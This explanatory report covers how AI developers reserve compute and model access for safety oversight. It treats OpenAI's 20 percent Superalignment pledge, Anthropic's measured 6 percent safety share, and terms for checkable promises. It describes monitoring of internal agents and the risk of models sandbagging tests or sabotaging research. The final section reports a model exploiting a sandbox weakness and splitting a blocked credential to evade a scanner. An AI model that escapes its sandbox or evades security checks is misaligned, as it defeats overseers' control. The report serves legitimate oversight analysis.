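# Setting aside compute and capability gains for AI oversight before deployment

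## What a developer can set aside, and for what

Companies that build large AI models depend on compute, the processing capacity for training a model and running it afterwards. Compute is supplied by specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power that feeds them. It is the biggest expense for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually measure compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 processor. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The estimates have wide margins, and Anthropic's true figure could be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.7 million.

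A developer can reserve part of its compute for making its models safer and for checking them. Such a reserve, called a set-aside, can also consist of staff, money or access to a model, provided that the developer bars other uses of it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to set aside 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed a legal minimum in *How to pace the US frontier*.

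In the short run, a developer has to take the compute it reserves for oversight from its other uses. Anthropic says its current capacity reflects purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which cites the company's share prospectus. Anthropic can rent more compute at short notice, but typically at a higher price per unit.

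### One block of chips over a month

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute among three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm, or makes their behaviour easier to check. Customer inference runs finished models for outside users, who want questions answered or code written. (Inference is the general word for running a trained model.)

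At Anthropic's average rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 5 percent of its compute cost about $75 million a month.

If the block serves customers, it brings in revenue immediately. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in those six months and took in $16.29 billion, so a block earning the average return would have brought in roughly $500 million in a month. Customers notice quickly if the block is taken away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying users of Claude running into usage limits and outages because server capacity had fallen behind demand.

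The same chips bring in no revenue that month if they are used for capability research. Most of them will probably not be training the next product. In an analysis of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development spending. Much of the rest goes to experiments, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. This work produces a stronger model some months later. If the developer takes the block of chips away from capability research, it delays that model and everything it would have built with the model's help.

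A month of safety research produces knowledge, such as a better method for detecting deception or a training technique that holds up under pressure. There is no agreed unit for this knowledge, but Gan measures it by its effect on the hazard, the probability per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Moving a block out of safety research doesn't reduce that month's revenue or delay releases, which partly explains why a developer under commercial pressure might do it.

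Gan's formulas give rough estimates of these losses. The estimates assume a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The table shows the effects of moving the block to safety research from either of the other two uses, with the starting level of each result set at 100.

| | Starting split | Customers give up the block | Capability research gives up the block |
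|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, share of compute | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Safety research, share of compute | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Customer inference, share of compute | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Pace of capability research | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Rate of safety learning | 100 | 121 | 121 |
| Value of customer services | 100 | 94 | 100 |

Doubling safety compute increases safety learning by about a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute (a developer learns from watching its released models, for instance) and that the other half has diminishing returns. One month of the extra learning lowers the hazard in every later month by a little under 2 percent. If the compute comes from serving customers, they lose about 6 percent of the value of their services for that month, and the loss ends when the compute is returned. If it comes from capability research,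 that research loses about a day and a half of progress, which delays every later model, although growing compute shortens the delay over time.

The square roots used to calculate these figures are assumptions, and the size of the safety effect depends on a judgment about risk that Gan takes from AI Futures Project. The direction of each loss is better supported than its size.

A developer also can't reassign chips between uses as freely as the table implies. Anthropic describes its compute as one fungible pool but, as Gan points out, it warns in its prospectus that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Some customer inference runs on hardware owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to reassign that hardware to research.

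### Setting aside a capability gain

A developer can allocate capability gains as well as chips. Each new model can do things the last one could not, and the gains on research tasks have been large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test.

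A developer sets such a gain aside by putting its newest model to work on safety before selling the model or using it to build the next one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small demonstration of this work by Anthropic in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude received an open-ended safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum, and over 800 cumulative hours they closed 97 percent of the performance gap that defined the task. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The compute cost roughly $18,000, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half minute in the first half of 2026. The result comes from a single task in a demonstration by the company that sells the model. The agents also had a score they could work towards, and results may be quite different on safety problems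 without one.

Unlike a chip, a model can be copied, so it can serve customers, run capability experiments and do safety research at the same time if there are enough chips. A developer that sets a capability gain aside therefore mostly gives up time, the weeks in which it forgoes sales of the new model and its own engineers keep working with the old one. Delay alone is not a set-aside, though. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it put off training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a postponement gives people time but no stronger tool to use in the meantime, since the stronger model does not yet exist.

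The practice is also risky. AI Futures Project worries about models that could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves rather than to their developers. A model able and inclined to do this would be a poor choice for safety research, so the developer has to do some checking before relying on its work.

### What the reserve buys

A developer can set aside compute and model access for four kinds of work labeled as safety, and these differ most in how long their benefits last.

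Research done in advance is meant to solve a problem before a dangerous model exists. Its results can protect every later model, and Gan assumes in the main case that the knowledge never loses value. This assumption is optimistic, because a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Gan relaxes it in a separate exercise.

Developers test a model before release to find out what it can and will do. Thorough testing takes compute as well as staff, because a model may score low on purpose or because the company trained it to. To catch this, AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and using automated auditors to search the company's research records for signs that the model was trained to score low. The results apply only to the model tested, so the next model needs its own tests.

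Monitoring a model takes compute for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic monitors its own agents, which are copies of Claude that carry out multi-step work on its systems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 of them were working at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One automated system checks every action before it takes effect, and another reviews the records afterwards. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the first blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. The second flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. These counts measure the monitors' workload but don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed, which is the number a safety case would need.

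Lasting oversight bodies are teams or organisations that keep testing, monitoring or auditing from one model to the next. They need salaries, legal standing and access more than they need chips. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automating its own research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this account rested substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. METR worked from a draft of the company's internal review and from answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has since said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will go further and embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

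Other bodies work through corporate control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove the directors who will form a majority of its board. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal control teams, independent auditors and a board committee. Gan observes that the accord sets no figure for safety compute and does not specify which other use of compute should be reduced to provide it.

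### Before which deployment?

External deployment means giving outsiders the use of a model, and internal deployment means the developer's own use of it. For years, internal use hardly counted as deployment because a handful of engineers trying out a system posed little danger. Thirty thousand agents with access to a company's code and experiments pose a greater danger. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the model completed most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it.

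This makes the phrase "before deployment" ambiguous. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses agents built on it for research from February, and sells it from May. Safety work in April comes before deployment if deployment means the sale, but two months after the model could first tamper with the training of its successor. A rule based on the date of sale would not address that risk.

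AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The public would then probably have most models before their developers could use them to automate research, the reverse of the usual order. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap".

A developer cannot put every safeguard in place before any internal use, because testing a model and using it for safety research both require running it. A more workable cutoff is scaled deployment, meaning wide use of the model by outside customers or by the developer's own large fleets of agents. A set-aside meant to precede scaled deployment has to be in place before whichever of the two comes first.

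### A percentage of what?

Developers and reformers mostly state the size of a set-aside as a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. If a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, 10 percent of research compute is 5 units, or 5 percent of all compute. If research takes 75 units, the same 10 percent is 7.5 units, and if research takes 25, it is 2.5. A developer could therefore keep a promise of 10 percent of research compute and still halve the compute it sets aside for safety, by moving half its research chips to serving customers. By the estimates Gan collects, research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

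Safety research's share can look very different when measured against all compute than when measured against research compute alone. AI Futures Project's example of a strict rule gives 70 percent of compute to outside customers, 25 percent to safety research and 5 percent to capability research. Safety research therefore gets about 83 percent of research compute.

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of research compute in one week of July 2026. That estimate has to be converted before it can be compared with a share of all compute, and the conversion needs care because published accounts define research differently. Tom's Hardware, for example, calculates a single figure for Anthropic's training, research and internal use, which includes compute used by an agent that tidies up billing software.

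If a developer sets aside a fixed share of its whole fleet, the number of chips set aside grows with the fleet, but a share of the chips it owns today stays the same number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the chips a developer owns at the start of a year would be a twentieth of its fleet by the end.

People who accept the case for a set-aside and agree on the base can still disagree about how large it should be, whether it should come from customers or capability research, whether to use it now or hold it for a stronger model, and who should check it. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, and the people best able to tell the two apart work for the developer.

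## Promises of a fixed share, from 20 percent to one third

OpenAI made its promise of 20 percent on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team named Superalignment. The team was to work on superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people), which the company thought could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

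Their plan needed a great deal of compute. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher and run it on a vast scale to align more capable systems. Before relying on it, they would have to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade unaided and search it automatically for bad behaviour. They would also have to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their checks caught them. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems and acknowledged that they might fail.

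OpenAI promised only 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but Leike and some of the press left out the words "secured to date" when describing the promise. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire until 2027.

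### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews researchers can ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. The sources said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below the promised level and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Kahn's questions. The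 team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the staff revolted. Altman came back, but Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

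Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike wrote under his own name, after he resigned, that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The shortage is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

The most specific figure came two years later, in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and others, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, says the New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew doesn't specify whether this was a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of everything OpenAI was running at the time, and the difference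 matters a good deal.

### OpenAI's account

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would uphold the promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He described it as a commitment of at least 20 percent of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", over a multi-year period. He also said the company had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep the promise, so Kwon could say yes without giving one.

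Altman repeated the company-wide version the next day in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. He promised at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to 20%".

The 2023 announcement partly supports the company's account. Sutskever and Leike called their team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", but they also expected many other teams to contribute. Those teams could have used the compute for the same purpose, so Superalignment's shortage of compute doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its promise.

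The purpose is harder to reconcile. In 2023, OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts across the entire company" includes that existing work. On this wider reading, OpenAI could meet part of its promise with compute it would have used anyway. The change also fits what Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote when Leike left. They described an approach built around rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical methods for future ones.

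### A fixed stock in a growing fleet

OpenAI promised 20 percent of its stock of compute at the time, and its fleet of chips has grown since. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

The table shows what these readings would amount to if total compute tripled every year, which is an assumption for illustration and not a measurement of OpenAI's fleet. Total compute would be 1 unit in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth. A fifth of the original stock stays at 0.2 units, so its share of the total falls by two thirds every year. For comparison, the top row shows what many readers probably took the promise to mean.

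| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock a year for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

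Someone who took the promise to cover the whole fleet would expect 40 times as much compute over the four years as someone who took it to mean a fifth of the 2023 stock spread evenly. A fifth of the 2023 stock would also become a small share of the total at other growth rates. If compute only doubled each year, it would be 2.5 percent of the total in the fourth year. If compute quadrupled each year, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's did in 2025, it would be 0.3 percent.

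The arithmetic also affects how bad the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent looks. Compared with 20 percent, it is a shortfall of at least nine tenths. But the figure may be a share of OpenAI's total compute while the team existed, and the company may have meant to spread the 20 percent evenly over time. If so, and if total compute tripled smoothly, the team should have had 5 percent of the total in July 2023 and about 2 percent by May 2024. It would have received too little for most of that time, but the shortfall would have been much smaller than nine tenths. If OpenAI instead meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, 1 to 2 percent could have been all it had promised for that period.

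The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise on that last reading. Making up the difference would take around half a percent of its compute in the final year if the fleet had grown as in the table. OpenAI could even use old hardware, because the promise covered compute it had secured by the middle of 2023. It could therefore satisfy the text while giving alignment research a very small part of its capacity, though this doesn't show that the company planned it that way.

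### One third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to allocate at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, wrote the paper with 23 others, and most of the group were academics. The journal Science published the final version on 20 May 2024.

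The proposal measures the share in money, and a research budget pays for salaries as well as chips. A company could therefore reach one third by hiring many safety researchers and still leave them as short of compute as Superalignment was. The proposal also covers a much broader range of work than OpenAI's 2023 pledge, including oversight of capable models, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defending against criminals who use AI.

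Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending far more on this work. Developers can't solve these problems just by training bigger models, because some kinds of unreliability don't improve with size and others get worse. Researchers have done comparatively little on many of them (the paper cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety), so additional effort may help a lot. And being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

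These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a fifth or a half about as well as a third. The paper doesn't calculate the number, and comes closest to justifying it when it remarks that one third would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. That is true if capability research also gets a third, but if it gets everything outside safety, the split is two to one in favor of capabilities. The publication figure can't be used to measure how far budgets are from the target either, because it counts papers, and a paper can cost almost nothing or need thousands of chips.

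A round number may be a reasonable way to express a judgment when nobody can calculate the right share. Bengio and colleagues say they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. But nothing in the paper shows that a company would be wrong to spend a quarter or a tenth instead.

The proposal has one clear advantage over OpenAI's pledge in that the amount grows with the budget. If a developer uses half its compute for research and divides that compute in the same proportions as its money, one third of research is about 17 percent of all its compute each year. In the fourth year of the illustration above, that is more than 20 times what a fifth of the 2023 stock would provide.

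At least one later proposal explains how it chose its number. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), asked for a quarter of compute. ptd based the figure on nuclear power, where safety measures often account for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs at the low end. The comparison suggests that an industry can bear such a cost, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much risk a quarter of an AI developer's compute would remove. The post got little attention, but unlike the better-known proposals, it sets its deadline by capability. The quarter would be due when models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

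### The terms of a checkable promise

Suppose a developer pledged that in every quarter from 2027 to 2030, at least 10 percent of all its compute would go to a named group for research on controlling models stronger than the ones it sells. An outside auditor would publish the figure within 60 days, and if the developer fell short, it would start no larger training run until it had made up the difference. The numbers are placeholders, but an outsider could tell after each quarter whether the developer had kept its pledge. OpenAI's pledge did not specify most of these terms.

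A promise of a fixed share has to make clear what total the share is taken from. OpenAI didn't define "compute we've secured", which could mean only chips in operation or also include chips on order. The developer also needs a unit. If it counts chips, it can give oversight its oldest ones. Counting H100-equivalent hours corrects for differences in chip speed and for idle time.

A short period prevents a developer from leaving everything until the end. A quarter would suit OpenAI, which already budgets its compute quarterly. A week would probably be too short, because one large experiment could distort the result. For the same reason, Anthropic's estimate for a single week of July 2026 is weak evidence about its usual practice.

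The promise should also name a recipient, since a team that expects a definite amount of compute will notice if it doesn't arrive. This protection ends if the developer disbands the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment after ten months, so the developer would have to state who gets the compute in that case.

The definition of safety work may be the hardest term to settle, as a newer 20 percent figure from OpenAI shows. In August 2026, the company estimated that its system for monitoring models would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the inference it monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* refers to companies already dedicating 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but the article explains that OpenAI was not claiming this. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for the monitored inference.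 Monitoring would use another 10, so a developer that counted it as safety work could report a 10 percent share without doing any research. Monitoring is useful, but developers should count it separately from research on future models when they promise a share.

Someone outside the company must be able to verify the amount. Only OpenAI's employees could see the shortfall, and their exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and would change it. Still, the public heard about the missing compute only after the team had gone.

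On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI commentator Zvi. The assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. The initial assessments cover the alignment of models and the safeguards around them, rather than the share of compute used for safety. To check that share, the assessors would also need records of who used which chips.

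Finally, the 2023 pledge specified no consequences for a breach. In practice, OpenAI's reputation suffered and it lost staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports, citing former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that nearly half of the employees who had once worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Such losses may embarrass a developer, but they leave it with fewer people to do the safety work.

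A stronger consequence would hold back something the developer wants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. The statement doesn't mention a share of compute, but a developer could attach the same condition to one, as in the example above. OpenAI also wrote that pausing its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards. A company that penalises itself for missing a target would face the same problem, which is the main argument for putting minimum shares into law.

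## What developers have been measured setting aside

Anthropic is the only large US developer that has published an estimate of the share of its compute that goes to safety. It released the estimate on 17 September 2026, together with measurements of how much of its research Claude leads and how closely the company oversees its agents. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together, and the company hoped that others would measure the same things. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

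### One week in July

Anthropic examined how it used all of its compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. Within the research that Claude led, the safety share was about 12 percent. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the same two figures.

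The 6 percent figure includes Claude-led research. That research must therefore have used about half of all research compute or less, because 12 percent of a larger share would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, safety work led by Claude would have taken 3 percent of all research compute. The other 3 percent would have come from the remaining three quarters, where the safety share would have been only 4 percent.

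The gap may exist because safety researchers hand more of their experiments to Claude than their colleagues do. It may also come from large training runs, which use a great deal of compute, nearly all of it for capability. If Anthropic classes those runs as led by people, the safety share outside Claude-led work will look low regardless of how researchers divide their time.

The gap matters more as Claude leads more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track, among other things, whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. If Claude-led research grew from a quarter to three quarters of research compute and both safety shares stayed as in the example, the overall safety share would rise from 6 to 10 percent, but both shares may well change. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measurements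 regularly, and a few more rounds would show which way the shares are moving.

Some press accounts merged the two figures. Ghaffary, in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that "between 6 to 12%" of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Anthropic measured shares of research compute, not all compute, and counted safety work in general, not just monitoring. The two figures are also not the ends of a range, because the 12 percent applies only to Claude-led research, which the 6 percent already includes.

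EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Claude-led research used about 12 percent of research compute. This is probably a mistake, because Reuters, Globes and Bloomberg all treat the 12 percent as the share of Claude-led research that went to safety, although Bloomberg makes other errors. If EconoTimes is right, the safety share of Claude-led research is unknown, but the overall figure of 6 percent is unaffected.

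### What counted as safety

Anthropic had to decide how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example in which OpenAI's models tended to forget their instructions during long tasks. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, and remembering instructions also makes a model a better product.

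According to Soni, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research and called its figures conservative for that reason. The rule implies that work serving safety more than capability counted as safety research, even if it also made models somewhat stronger.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule for developers that publish their use of compute. They would count work as capability research if it improves capability at all, regardless of its effect on safety. They admit that the line is hard to draw and has many edge cases.

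The table applies four rules to the same 100 units of research compute. The breakdown is invented so that Anthropic's rule gives 6 percent. Of the 100 units, 4 go to safety work that doesn't affect capability, 2 to work that mainly serves safety but also helps capability, 5 to work that serves both equally, and 89 to work that serves only capability.

| Rule | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|
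| Any work that helps safety is safety research | 11% |
| Work that serves both aims equally counts half | 8.5% |
| Work that serves both aims equally is capability research (Anthropic) | 6% |
| Any work that helps capability is capability research (Dean and Larsen) | 4% |

Anthropic's rule gives a lower share than the first two rules and a higher share than the last. The differences grow with the amount of mixed work a developer does. AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed, and if that's right, the choice of rule could matter far more than in this example. A developer could deal with much of the problem by publishing its share under two rules.

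Someone also has to apply the rule to a very large number of computing jobs. In the procedure Dean and Larsen recommend, the company logs each job's owner, code, data, chips and hours. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. Finally, it publishes the result with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those it classed as non-capability work.

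An auditor can compare total logged hours with the size of the developer's fleet. A job's purpose is much harder to check, because a safety experiment and a capability experiment may run similar code on similar data. Anthropic's point about verifiability therefore applies better to its total compute than to the 6 percent. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure would be unreliable for a company under pressure to cheat, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's safety share.

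### The limits of a single week

A developer's use of compute can change a lot from one week to the next. Suppose safety research uses 6 units a week and capability research uses 94. If a training run that takes 30 of those 94 units ends and the developer uses those chips to serve customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6 to 8.6 percent without any additional safety work. Starting a large run would lower the share even if safety work stayed the same.

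One week also can't show a trend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a developer's total compute quadruples in a year while its safety compute doubles, the share going to safety halves. Critics could then accurately cite the falling share, and the developer could accurately cite the growing amount.

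The July figures may already be out of date, because Anthropic paused some of its training in August and later moved staff to safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

The company also chose which week to measure, classified the work and published the result itself. It plans to let its embedded outside evaluators monitor these metrics, which would help, especially if they could choose the weeks. Even a well-audited share would measure only how much compute goes into safety research, and a developer could spend 6 percent of its research compute on experiments that teach it very little.

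### From research compute to all compute

Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with a pledge like OpenAI's 20 percent requires knowing what share of Anthropic's compute goes to research.

Safety's 6 percent share of research compute comes to roughly 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Free use of Claude cost up to $640 million, or about 7 percent. That leaves about 66 percent for training, research and internal use, and 6 percent of that is about 4 percent of the total.

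This result assumes that the week in July resembled the first half of the year, which had ended two weeks earlier, but the split can change quickly. In the first half of 2025, training, research and internal use accounted for 52 to 56 percent of compute spending, so the same 6 percent of research would have been a little over 3 percent of the total.

It also counts all the compute left over in the accounting as AI research, although some of it is other internal use of Claude. If AI research actually took only half of all compute, the safety share would be 3 percent of the total.

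Finally, the conversion treats a share of money as a share of compute. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so research can take a larger share of spending than of the calculations performed. This and the other assumptions could change the result by about one percentage point, which would not bring it close to 20 percent.

Dean and Larsen wrote a sample disclosure with made-up numbers to show what a disclosure might contain. The numbers look similar, with 64 percent of all compute going to capability research and 4 percent to other research, but they aren't a second measurement.

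At Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate, four percent is still about $30 million a week. The April demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked on a safety problem cost $18,000, so a week's safety compute would pay for about 1,700 such experiments. The 6 percent of research compute is less than a fifth of the one third that Bengio and colleagues proposed, although they counted money rather than compute and included a wider range of work.

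### What is known about the other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a comparable figure. There are two partial figures for OpenAI, the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent for the Superalignment team and OpenAI's own 20 percent estimate for monitoring, but neither is the share of the company's compute that goes to safety. There are no such partial figures for the other three companies.

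Outside analysts can't easily work out how much developers spend on safety research. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, though it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Safety research falls somewhere within these categories, and an analyst would need the developer's own records of what each job was for to isolate it.

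Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips for search, social media and advertising, so even a generous safety programme would be a tiny share of their total compute. Research compute for AI models would be a fairer base for comparison, but these companies would have to define it.

People sometimes compare developers by counting their publications. They collect the titles on each company's website, have a language model sort them into safety, capability and other work, and calculate the safety share. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what a company chooses to publish.

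Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their best capability research secret and much less reason to hide safety research. Suppose a company completes 100 projects of equal size, 6 on safety and 94 on capability. If it publishes all 6 safety projects and 14 capability projects, safety makes up 30 percent of its publications. If it later publishes another 40 capability projects, that share drops to 10 percent, although safety is still 6 percent of its research.

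Other errors understate the share of a developer's research that goes to safety. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate website, so a count that covers only its main research page misses that work. Google DeepMind publishes many papers on scientific applications, which lower its safety share but don't show how it divides the research on its main language models.

Another weakness of the publication estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite is that it covers the whole field, including universities with very little compute. Publication counts are a poor guide to how a developer uses its compute, though they may help show how much it shares with other researchers.

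### Pauses that followed incidents

Developers also gave up time and staff for safety in 2026. Anthropic's policy once required it to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, that the company removed this requirement in February. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones went ahead. Its new policy sets public goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic therefore had no rule requiring it to pause when a series of incidents began that summer.

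OpenAI's first pause of this kind concerned a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The task instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

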